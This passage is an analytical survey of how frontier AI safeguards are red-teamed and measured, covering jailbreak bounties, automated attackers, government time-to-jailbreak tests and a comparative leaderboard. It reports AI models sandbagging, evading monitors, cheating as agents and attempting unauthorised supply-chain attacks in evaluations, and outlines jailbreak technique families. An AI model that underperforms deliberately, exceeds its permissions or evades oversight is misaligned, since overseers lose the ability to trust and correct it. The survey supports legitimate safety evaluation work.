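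A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is weak evidence about the most capable attackers. The 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system produced none, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version's record did not last long either. By May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported an automated attack that got 92–100% of its harmful biology requests past the deployed classifiers on three Claude models, while reducing the models' capability by less than 5%.

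Anthropic has since automated more of its own attacks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met its goal of an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 gives figures for the system, called Anvil, in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). In one bounty on a biology classifier, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one question out of eight, plus weaker ones for three others. Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than the human testers in 23 of 24 test settings and tied in the other. Some searches that had taken weeks now take hours, so a developer can repeat the attack after every repair. Anvil's results also mean that earlier bounties probably understated what a well-equipped attacker could do.

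None of these tests can show whether the classifier is switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that for 11 months Anthropic's biology classifiers did not cover its contractors' exchanges with the model.

### Missed harm and false positives

A classifier can stop more attacks by blocking more requests of every kind, as the 2025 prototype did. How much this matters depends on how rare harmful requests are.

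Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest will block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one in a hundred blocked requests is harmful, even though the classifier classifies 99.9% of all requests correctly.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the harm and on who gets turned away. Turning away a hundred innocent people to stop one seems reasonable if that one wants a nerve agent, but not if he wants a crude poem. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so the increase affects students and chemists more than the average suggests.

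In this example, raising the catch rate from 99% to 99.9% would stop at most one more harmful request, while halving the false positives would spare about 5,000 harmless ones. Given the same 10 million requests, the prototype would refuse 4.4 million. The more practical 2025 version would cause 38,000 additional refusals, and the final 2026 version would refuse 5,000 requests. Anthropic describes the change from the 2025 version to the 2026 version as an 87% drop. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original two-classifier design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, or 7,300 of the 10 million requests. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from better training and thresholds, or from differences in the traffic, rather than from the new design.

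Screening in two stages makes the trade-off less severe. The probe in the final version passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, which would be 550,000 of the 10 million requests. Nearly all of these are false alarms, but they only use some of the developer's computation and don't affect the user.

A developer can also flag a conversation for review without blocking it. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 rate the safety of each conversation just after it replied. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this flagged 94% of the high-priority cases that a stronger classifier had identified. Blocking at that rate would turn away 100,000 harmless requests in the example. The same error rate is much more tolerable when the ratings are used only to choose which conversations to examine first, and this method has uncovered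 large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. However, the user already has the answer by the time the conversation is flagged. The 94% also leaves out any harm that both systems overlooked.

The catch rate in the example is optimistic because it applies to attackers who ask only once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone with a universal jailbreak hardly needs to retry, and the catch rate for that person may be close to zero.

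### How a finding becomes a repair

The simplest repair is to train the model on the successful attack, paired with the response it should have given. Developers do this routinely, but the resistance the model learns can be too narrow. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to resist successful attacks in ordinary text did not reliably resist similar ones in code, which was one reason they turned to separate classifiers.

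A classifier is easier to retrain, and it may need very few examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started with one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods. A language model used each example to write about 1,000 similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then trained a classifier on these variants and on harmless requests, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same as before. The success rate of attacks using the same methods fell by a factor of more than 240. The result depended heavily on the number of variants and less on the quality of the model that wrote them.

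Some repairs need no training. In the bargaining experiment, Wang and colleagues turned records of the agents' losses into short written rules and added them to the agents' instructions. After that, most of the previously successful tactics failed. A trained opponent could still look for tactics that the rules did not cover.

Adversarial training repeats the attack and the repair thousands of times. Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model, this way. In each round, the defending model gets an ordinary task, such as searching the web for a user. The attacker has a goal, such as making the defender leak data, and may alter one thing that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a single search result. It tests versions of its attack on the defender, sees how it responds and submits the best one. Automatic checks throw out attacks that break the rules. The attacker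 earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Both models then learn from the result.

The defender has to finish the task because otherwise it could win by refusing everything. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) addresses the same problem by mixing harmless requests into the defender's training and rewarding helpful answers to them.

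OpenAI also tested whether the attacker needs to learn. The researchers trained copies of a small defender against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could try out its attacks first, and a model that learned alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on tests kept out of training. This is good evidence that the loop itself helps, because the defenders started out the same and faced the same kind of task.

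### Whether repairs stop new attacks

Almost any repair will block the attack that prompted it. For example, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after Anthropic retrained a classifier for Claude Fable 5 in response to a reported flaw, the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An attack that the developer has not seen is a harder test, and such attacks can differ slightly or greatly from known ones.

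Peng and colleagues also tested variants of the six methods that their classifier had not learned from, such as the same trick with a different code. The attacks' success rate fell by 93.6%, compared with 99.6% for the familiar versions. That is still a large effect, but the variants were altered versions of old methods rather than new methods. Filters that looked for fixed patterns of text did almost as well as the classifier on familiar attacks and noticeably worse on the variants.

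Defences can sometimes stop whole families of attack that were absent from their training. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts parts of the model's internals. When its training included only plainly worded harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% after training on three families of attack. It also refused about 10% of requests in a test of excessive refusal, which suggests that some of its success against unfamiliar attacks came from general caution.

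*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. A probe on one small open-weight model caught most plainly worded harmful requests but none that an automated search had rewritten in fluent prose. On a second model, the same kind of probe caught 49% of the rewritten requests. A developer therefore cannot assume that a block rate measured on one kind of attack, or on one model, will hold for another.

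The broadest evidence comes from GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on attacks written by GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole sets of tasks from training, including all those involving coding agents. After training, the model resisted more than half the attacks on every one of these tests, and 89% on the best. It also resisted every human-written attack from a 2025 competition. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. When OpenAI announced the work, it said it had also checked for excessive refusals and lost capability, and it attributed the gains to real resistance.

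So the repairs generalised, though less well to less familiar attacks. The fresh attacks also came from the same model that had supplied the training material, and an attacker trained specifically against GPT-5.6 might do better. GPT-Red was trained less on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden information, so the results are better evidence about planted instructions than about jailbreaks for weapons advice.

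Attackers who can adapt to a published defence have generally beaten it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study in which attackers got past 12 defences and another in which they got past all eight they tried. Two defences tested by Nasr and colleagues let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of attacks adapted to them.

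Could a developer eventually find and repair everything? Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that it could, under three conditions. In every round, testing must have at least some minimum chance, *ε*, of finding each attack that still works. The developer must repair every attack that testing finds, and later updates must not undo the repairs. If there are *N* possible attacks, the chance that any of them still works after *t* rounds is then at most

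*N*(1 − *ε*)ᵗ

With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, a developer needs about 990 rounds to be 95% sure that none is left. Doubling the number of attacks adds only about 70 rounds, but lowering the chance of finding each one to 0.1% raises the total to about 9,900. Attacks that are hard to find therefore matter much more than a large number of easy ones, which is a reason to add different kinds of testers rather than more testers of the same kind.

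The proof assumes a fixed list of attacks, but real models keep gaining tools and accepting longer inputs. If the list grows without limit, the developer can still expect to repair any particular attack eventually, but there may be some unrepaired attack at every moment. A developer can check that its repairs work and last by saving old attacks and rerunning them after each update, but it has no comparable way to check *ε* for attacks that nobody has found.

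## Repeated government tests of successive models

Rerunning old attacks shows a developer whether its fixes still work, but not how long a skilled outsider would need to find a new attack. AISI has measured that time by having its experts attack successive generations of models. It began testing in November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, presents results from the first two years.

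### Two years of broken safeguards

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said his AISI team counts an attack only if it supports a harmful project that takes many exchanges with the model, so a single toxic reply is not enough.

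The best-known sign of progress comes from two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts tried to get both to help with biological misuse. They succeeded with the first in 10 minutes because an attack that was already public worked on it. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Protection was much weaker on other systems and for other kinds of request. One model that took Davies's team about five hours to break on biology took about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Recent models from different developers took between about 30 minutes and about five hours to break. Open-weight models took about as long as the less well defended closed ones, and their developers cannot repair a copy that someone has already downloaded. Even within one kind of misuse, AISI sometimes got an answer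 to a malicious request without any jailbreak.

AISI found that more capable models were only slightly better at resisting attacks. It used data from a competition it had run with Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents, and compared each model's resistance to a selection of those attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, which means that a linear fit to the GPQA scores explains less than 10% of the variation in robustness. GPQA is a crude measure of capability, as Davies concedes, and averaging over many kinds of request can hide a stronger effect in one of them. Still, a developer could hardly rely on its next model being safer just because it is more capable.

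### The record in 2026

In April 2026 AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to OpenAI, AISI's expert team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request the company had supplied, including long tasks that the model carried out as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that its launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that its other outside testers had found and verified, but this does not show whether AISI could have broken the safeguards again.

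AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI repaired what AISI reported each time. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its skill on public hacking benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each reported attack, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

This is the closest thing in the public record to a government version of the attack-and-repair experiments, and the result is discouraging. After OpenAI's repairs, a good team could evidently still find working attacks in an afternoon or so. The repairs may still have blocked the attacks that prompted them. In OpenAI's own automated testing with the safeguards on, the best universal jailbreak let the model complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks before the repairs and none afterward.

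| System | Type of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Leading model released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| One model, 2025 | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, several rounds, 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours |

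The six hours it took to jailbreak GPT-5.5 on cyber requests may be more fairly compared with the 10 minutes that a model lasted outside biology than with the seven hours from 2025. OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable at hacking in February 2026, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes strengthening cyber safeguards at every launch since then. The six-hour figure would be loosely consistent with developers extending to hacking the sort of effort they had already put into biology, but the models, requests and testing conditions all differed.

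Anthropic describes its own model more confidently. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers that redirect requests about hacking to an older, weaker model. AISI, Anthropic's own red team, bug bounty participants and other outsiders tested how robust these classifiers were. Based on this evidence, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. That is the company's overall verdict on several kinds of testing, so it can't be compared with the six-hour figure for GPT-5.5.

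The section on jailbreak testing in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes no result from AISI. Four private firms found no jailbreak that both unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model able to do the work. OpenAI's own searches found new attacks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company added protections against them. The card does not give the hours that the private firms spent, so readers cannot use their failure to estimate even the minimum effort an attacker would need.

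AISI did publish more about the newest models, but from tests with the safeguards switched off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 1 December, reports that both models solved a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. In July, AISI and the US body CAISI assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, which, according to AISI's summary, trails the leading closed US models at hacking. These tests measure capability and don't show how hard the safeguards are to break. They do show that the same time spent breaking safeguards now gives an attacker more, because six hours of work on GPT-6.2 Astra would unlock much greater hacking ability than six hours on a model from 2025.

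The published figures are also only some of AISI's results. AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies. Governments may therefore have a much fuller series of times than the few above.

### What an hour of expert time measures

Expert time is appealing because it comes close to measuring what defenders want to know, how much work an attacker must do to get a dangerous answer. A success rate on a fixed list of prompts is a poor measure of that work. But Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and the 40-fold figure illustrates how rough it is.

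The two times measure different tasks, so they don't show that inventing an attack had become 40 times harder. The 10 minutes covered finding and applying an attack that somebody else had invented, while the seven hours covered inventing one. If the second attack became public, the next person might need only minutes to use it, until the developer repaired the flaw. The comparison does show that the second system withstood the public attack that broke the first, or at least that AISI had to look for something else.

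Luck also affects how long an attack takes. Suppose two systems are equally hard to break, and every minute of work on either has the same small chance of success. If a team attacks each system once, there is about a 5% chance that one attack will take at least 40 times as long as the other, and about an 18% chance that it will take at least 10 times as long, a gap like that between 30 minutes and five hours. Real attacks are less random than this, because experts start with methods that have worked before. But a single time per system is a weak basis for ranking developers, and AISI would learn much more by having several teams attack the same system separately.

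A measure of the effort needed to jailbreak a model should include computing as well as hours of expert work, because an expert might spend an hour setting up an automated search that then runs for a week. OpenAI estimates that its automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 hours on a standard type of AI chip. Its figure for GPT-6 Astra is 200,000 hours, but that covers only part of the work, so the two figures do not show that testing shrank.

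Seven hours is not much in absolute terms. At $200 an hour, an expert's time would cost $1,400, far less than the top prizes in Anthropic's bounties. The stronger protection is that few people have the skill. AISI also notes that its measure counts whether a model complied with a request, not whether the answer was accurate or a novice could use it.

### Why the times might have risen

AISI attributes the gains in biology to developers adding layers of protection, including safety training and classifiers, and working harder to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks.

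The same model took five hours to break on biology and 10 minutes on other topics. Its general intelligence can't explain the gap, because that was the same in both cases, so the cause must be specific to biology. Developers had built classifiers for biology, and these probably explain part of the gap. The subject itself may also contribute. AISI points out that misuse is easier to block without inconveniencing anyone when few harmless requests resemble it.

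OpenAI's results for its GPT-6 models suggest the same conclusion, and they have the advantage that the company gave several models the same hostile prompts. It switched off the production classifiers for these tests.

| Model | Refused cyber attacks | Refused high-risk biology attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 97.3% |

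GPT-6 Luna is the cheapest and fastest of the GPT-6 models, yet it resisted attacks far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation. This suggests that the improvement came from new training rather than greater capability, though OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too much in general. The comparison also puts the older models at a disadvantage, because OpenAI's attacking programs had written the prompts to break earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which makes it less likely that the new models had memorised the attacks.

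These results don't isolate the contribution of red teaming. AISI reports its attacks to developers and helps them fix the flaws, so the systems it measures have already benefited from its advice. Davies's team worked this way with Anthropic on its classifiers and with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Nobody has published times for a comparable system whose developer got no such help. A developer that fixes what AISI finds may also become better defended against AISI's usual methods than against those of other teams. In that case, AISI's later times would overstate how long a different team would need.

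Developers also change other things between releases. They may move the riskiest abilities into a version for vetted customers, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done with hacking, and block those requests more aggressively for everyone else. The ordinary product then becomes harder to misuse because the developer has decided to serve fewer people with those abilities. The two systems in the 40-fold comparison may also have come from different companies, since AISI does not name them.

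Better attackers have the opposite effect, shortening the time needed to break a model. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If new tools made a team three times as fast, a model that took six hours to break would have taken 18 with the old ones. Roughly constant times could therefore hide a real improvement in the defences. This also applies to the rounds on GPT-5.6, because AISI knew the system better with each round.

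Access has a similar effect. When AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and OpenAI switched off some protections so that they could attack others one at a time. For GPT-5.6, they also saw the exact wording of the rules and learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A criminal would have none of this and would risk losing their account. AISI therefore probably needed fewer hours than a criminal would, and times from tests with different access are hard to compare.

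AISI could distinguish between some of these explanations by keeping last year's system and attacking it with this year's methods and the same access it has to the new one. Any difference in results would then come from the systems themselves. To find out how much red teaming had contributed, AISI would also need a copy of the new system without the fixes that its reports had prompted. Developers could build this copy because they know what those fixes were.

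### Models that recognise a test

Government testers also face the problem that a model may detect that it is being tested, and this gets worse as models improve. Such a model might refuse more firmly than it would with an ordinary user, which makes good results less reliable, though a successful jailbreak still counts. Separate classifiers don't detect tests in this way, so the time needed to jailbreak systems that depend on them is probably less affected than tests of the model's own behavior.

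Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measures how often a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in an alignment test. This happened in 11.7% of samples from an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex, 17.3% from an early GPT-5.4 and 22.1% from GPT-5.5. Apollo also gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on a test, to see whether it would hide its ability, or "sandbag". The model scored 99.6%, but it showed signs of recognising a test in 52% of those samples, sometimes explicitly calling it a sandbagging test, compared with none of the samples when it had no reason to do badly. It may have scored well because it recognised what Apollo was testing.

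Models can also guess wrong about what a test measures. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 completely misunderstood this in about 70% of samples. Hsu and Arnesen found that correct and incorrect descriptions of a test push scores in opposite directions, so a wrong guess could make a model look either better or worse than it is. Counting how often models mention being tested can also miss some of their awareness. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 for vetted partners, was often aware of being tested without saying so. OpenAI notes that if a newer model mentions tests less often, it may be less aware of them, or its awareness may be harder to see.

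Realistic scenarios are of limited help. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed-off part of its own research platform and took some steps to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and put together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Deliberate underperformance would be the most damaging response to a test, because a government could then clear a dangerous model as harmless. When AISI published its trends report, it had seen models underperform when told to, but never unprompted in its tests. It tried to detect underperformance with monitors that read a model's answers and reasoning, and with probes that check its internal activity for signs of deception. The probes worked well on small models, but both methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a longer task with tools,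 possibly because they confused honest mistakes with deliberate ones. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when its testers pushed it to evade the monitors.

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra's conduct show how much results can depend on the tester. OpenAI built a trap from the hardest tasks in a hacking evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. But in AISI's own pre-release simulations, reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, including attempts to tamper with software that other people rely on. AISI had a practical interest in the question because its own test agents had acted against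 real people and organisations in an incident in August.

Astra may have recognised OpenAI's trap, or its training may have covered situations like the one in OpenAI's test but not AISI's. It may also have taken AISI's simulation for a game, since another language model was generating the whole environment during the test. Both organisations ran their tests without active cyber safeguards, so neither ranking shows how often the released product would behave this way.

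## The same attacks run against rival developers' models

AISI's published times are not well suited to ranking developers, because its testers had different access to different systems and its trends report does not name the systems. A fairer comparison runs the same attacks against every model at about the same time. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, did this in the summer of 2026 and found very large differences between the models.

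### FAR.AI's leaderboard

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly by adapting ideas from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example by presenting it as a gap in a fictional document. The other 44 strengthen or disguise the attack, for example by giving the model a persona or encoding the text. The techniques combine into more than 100 million attacks, and the team tested 1,500. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the techniques for the other 500.

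The attacks had 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the goals include an explicit harmful intent, and the rest are requests for technical details that have little legitimate use, with no reason given. Outside specialists reviewed the technical goals and disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where harmful requests look more like ordinary ones.

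Running every attack on every goal against four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so the team filtered the attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 goals in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones. The team tested the remaining attacks on all 72 goals and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for a given model and domain if it succeeded on at least three quarters of them.

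| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expert guidance made the attacks much more effective. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Both sets did best against the same models and in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, only more efficiently.

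Without any jailbreak, the four models looked much more alike. When the team asked for each goal directly, ten times, no model helped with any of the 180 openly harmful goals. Of the 180 technical ones, Grok 4.5 helped at least once with 15, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. A buyer who tried a few dangerous questions would have learned almost nothing about which model was easy to jailbreak. The industry consortium MLCommons saw a similar problem in an earlier test of 39 text models. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that their average safety score fell by about 20 percentage points under attack.

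The age of the models does not explain the ranking. The attacks also produced no universal jailbreaks against Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous versions from Anthropic and OpenAI. Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 in biology, where the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks fell from ten to zero, but it did no better in the other four domains.

A zero in biology is weaker evidence than a zero in cyber because the grader missed more of the successful attacks in biology. When people checked 600 of its verdicts, they found that it had missed a third of the real successes in biology and 11% in cyber. Overall, it missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. If it missed a third of every attack's successes in biology, even an attack that always worked would score about 67% and fall short of the threshold. The misses can't be that evenly spread, since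 the same method found the ten biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3.

A result of zero also means less than it may seem to, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. AISI's experts, who could adapt their attacks, found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, often within hours. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's co-founder Adam Gleave estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both are compatible with FAR.AI's result, because the models are hard to break with new combinations of known tricks, but a skilled person with enough time can still do it.

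### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the ranking. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, because the standard covers only fixed attacks in five domains. But a developer whose model fails can't blame the limits of current science, because every defence it would need is public and already used in at least one competitor's product. Timm and colleagues recommend filters on requests and answers, monitors on the model's reasoning and internal activity, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. They also want developers to test combinations of attacks, because defences that stop each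 attack on its own may fail when an attacker combines several.

FAR.AI sets a minimum standard because an attacker refused by one company's model can try another's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its launch statement, suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet that standard.

FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear and to raise the standard as attacks improve. The July results predate GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Grok 4.7, so they are already a poor guide to which current model is safest. A model can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a benchmark of biology questions that SecureBio now reruns regularly. One Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026.

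### What a jailbreak costs

A tester can estimate the minimum average cost of finding a jailbreak even when nobody has found one. Suppose a tester tries 3,000 attacks on a model, each costing $10, and none succeeds. As in Kaur's calculation for clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At such a rate, an attacker drawing from the same pool of attacks would need more than 1,000 attempts on average, which would cost over $10,000.

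The tester spent $30,000 to establish the lower bound of $10,000. With this method the bound is always about a third of what the tester spent, so a bigger budget produces a higher bound for the same model. "Over $10,000" could describe a model that costs $11,000 to break or one that no attack in the pool would ever break.

FAR.AI's method adds a complication, which is that its attacker wants a jailbreak that works reliably. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and discards it if it fails on more than half. The survivors get a full test on 103 requests, including the first 8. If a prompt costs 10 cents, one candidate in 50 is universal and one in ten passes the first check, the expected cost is

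50 × (8 + 0.1 × 95) × $0.10 = $87.50

Giving every candidate the full test would cost $515. FAR.AI then raises the estimate if the successful attacks are very similar, because ten versions of one trick expose less of a weakness than ten different tricks.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
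| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure is over $14,200 in every domain. FAR.AI's launch statement gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, far below the $206 here. FAR.AI probably got the lower number by dividing total spending in the domain by the number of jailbreaks found, a simpler calculation that Timm and colleagues also describe.

The $14,200 bound looks too high. Timm and colleagues give the same bound whether an attacker screens candidates first or tests each one in full, even though screening cuts the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro in chemistry from about $3,300 to $307. Their formula gives nearly equal bounds only if almost every candidate passes the screening. If almost none passed, an attacker who screens would use about 8 prompts per candidate instead of 103, and the bound would drop to roughly $1,100.

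The ranking would stay the same after this correction, as it did under every change of settings the team tried. But the data would no longer support FAR.AI's claim that costs vary by more than a hundredfold. In the domains where Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke, the data would establish a gap of only about two to eleven times. The real gap could be much larger, since $1,100 would still be only a lower bound.

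All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

### Whether other testers agree

By November 2026 the developers had newer models, and Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker included results for several of them. The first two columns of figures show the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, and the last shows the share of runs in which the model cheated as an agent.

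| Model | Chemical | Biological | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

OpenAI's models again did better than Google's, but repeated attempts would narrow the difference. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried the chemical safeguards ten times would have a 13% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 44% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. After 100 attempts, the chances would be 76% and 99.7%. These percentages aren't comparable with FAR.AI's results, because one harmful answer is much easier to get than a jailbreak that works on three quarters of a domain.

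The ranking also depends on the hazard. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's test of cheating. In Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, however, Google's newest models were among the strongest. For a company choosing an agent to read its email, the prompt injection results are probably more relevant than results on chemical weapons.

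Oathout and colleagues describe a cyber test that Scale ran in September 2026. The two best closed models gave violating answers less than 1% of the time, compared with 44% for the leading open-weight model. Each of the 1,849 prompts was a single message using one of 20 tactics, and a language model judged whether the answer was both offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The test did not allow longer conversations, which could erase most of the closed models' advantage.

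Other rankings broadly support FAR.AI's. In August, security vendor F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

A US government test is harder to reconcile with those results. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the testers obtained a feasible plan for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid from each model in under 12 hours. Both results can be right, because the GAO used earlier versions than FAR.AI did in its final round and needed only one plan from each model. But the GAO's test is closer to the situation of somebody planning a single attack.

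OpenAI and Anthropic had tried a more direct comparison in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models resisted jailbreaks less well than its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude or o3 to help with simulated misuse. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models, so the tests did not measure the safety of the products people were using. Each may also have had an advantage on tests it had developed while working on its own models.

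### Who pays the testers

Most of these organisations do business with the companies they assess. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers. According to Faisal, it funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and it is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. It has not obviously favoured Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's November contest.

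Scale red-teams models for frontier developers, businesses and governments, and the article by Oathout and colleagues also advertises that work. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Scale also has a research agreement with the US government's AI testing centre, which produced a chemistry benchmark described in *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026). FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it also tests models for frontier developers.

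These ties could bias results in either direction. A tester might test a client's model less harshly, or might exaggerate the need for testing. FAR.AI and F5 agree about the top and bottom models, which is somewhat reassuring, but would be more so if they had used different kinds of attack.

### Open-weight models

FAR.AI left open-weight models off the first leaderboard. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that his team tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. He wants a separate standard for open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards.

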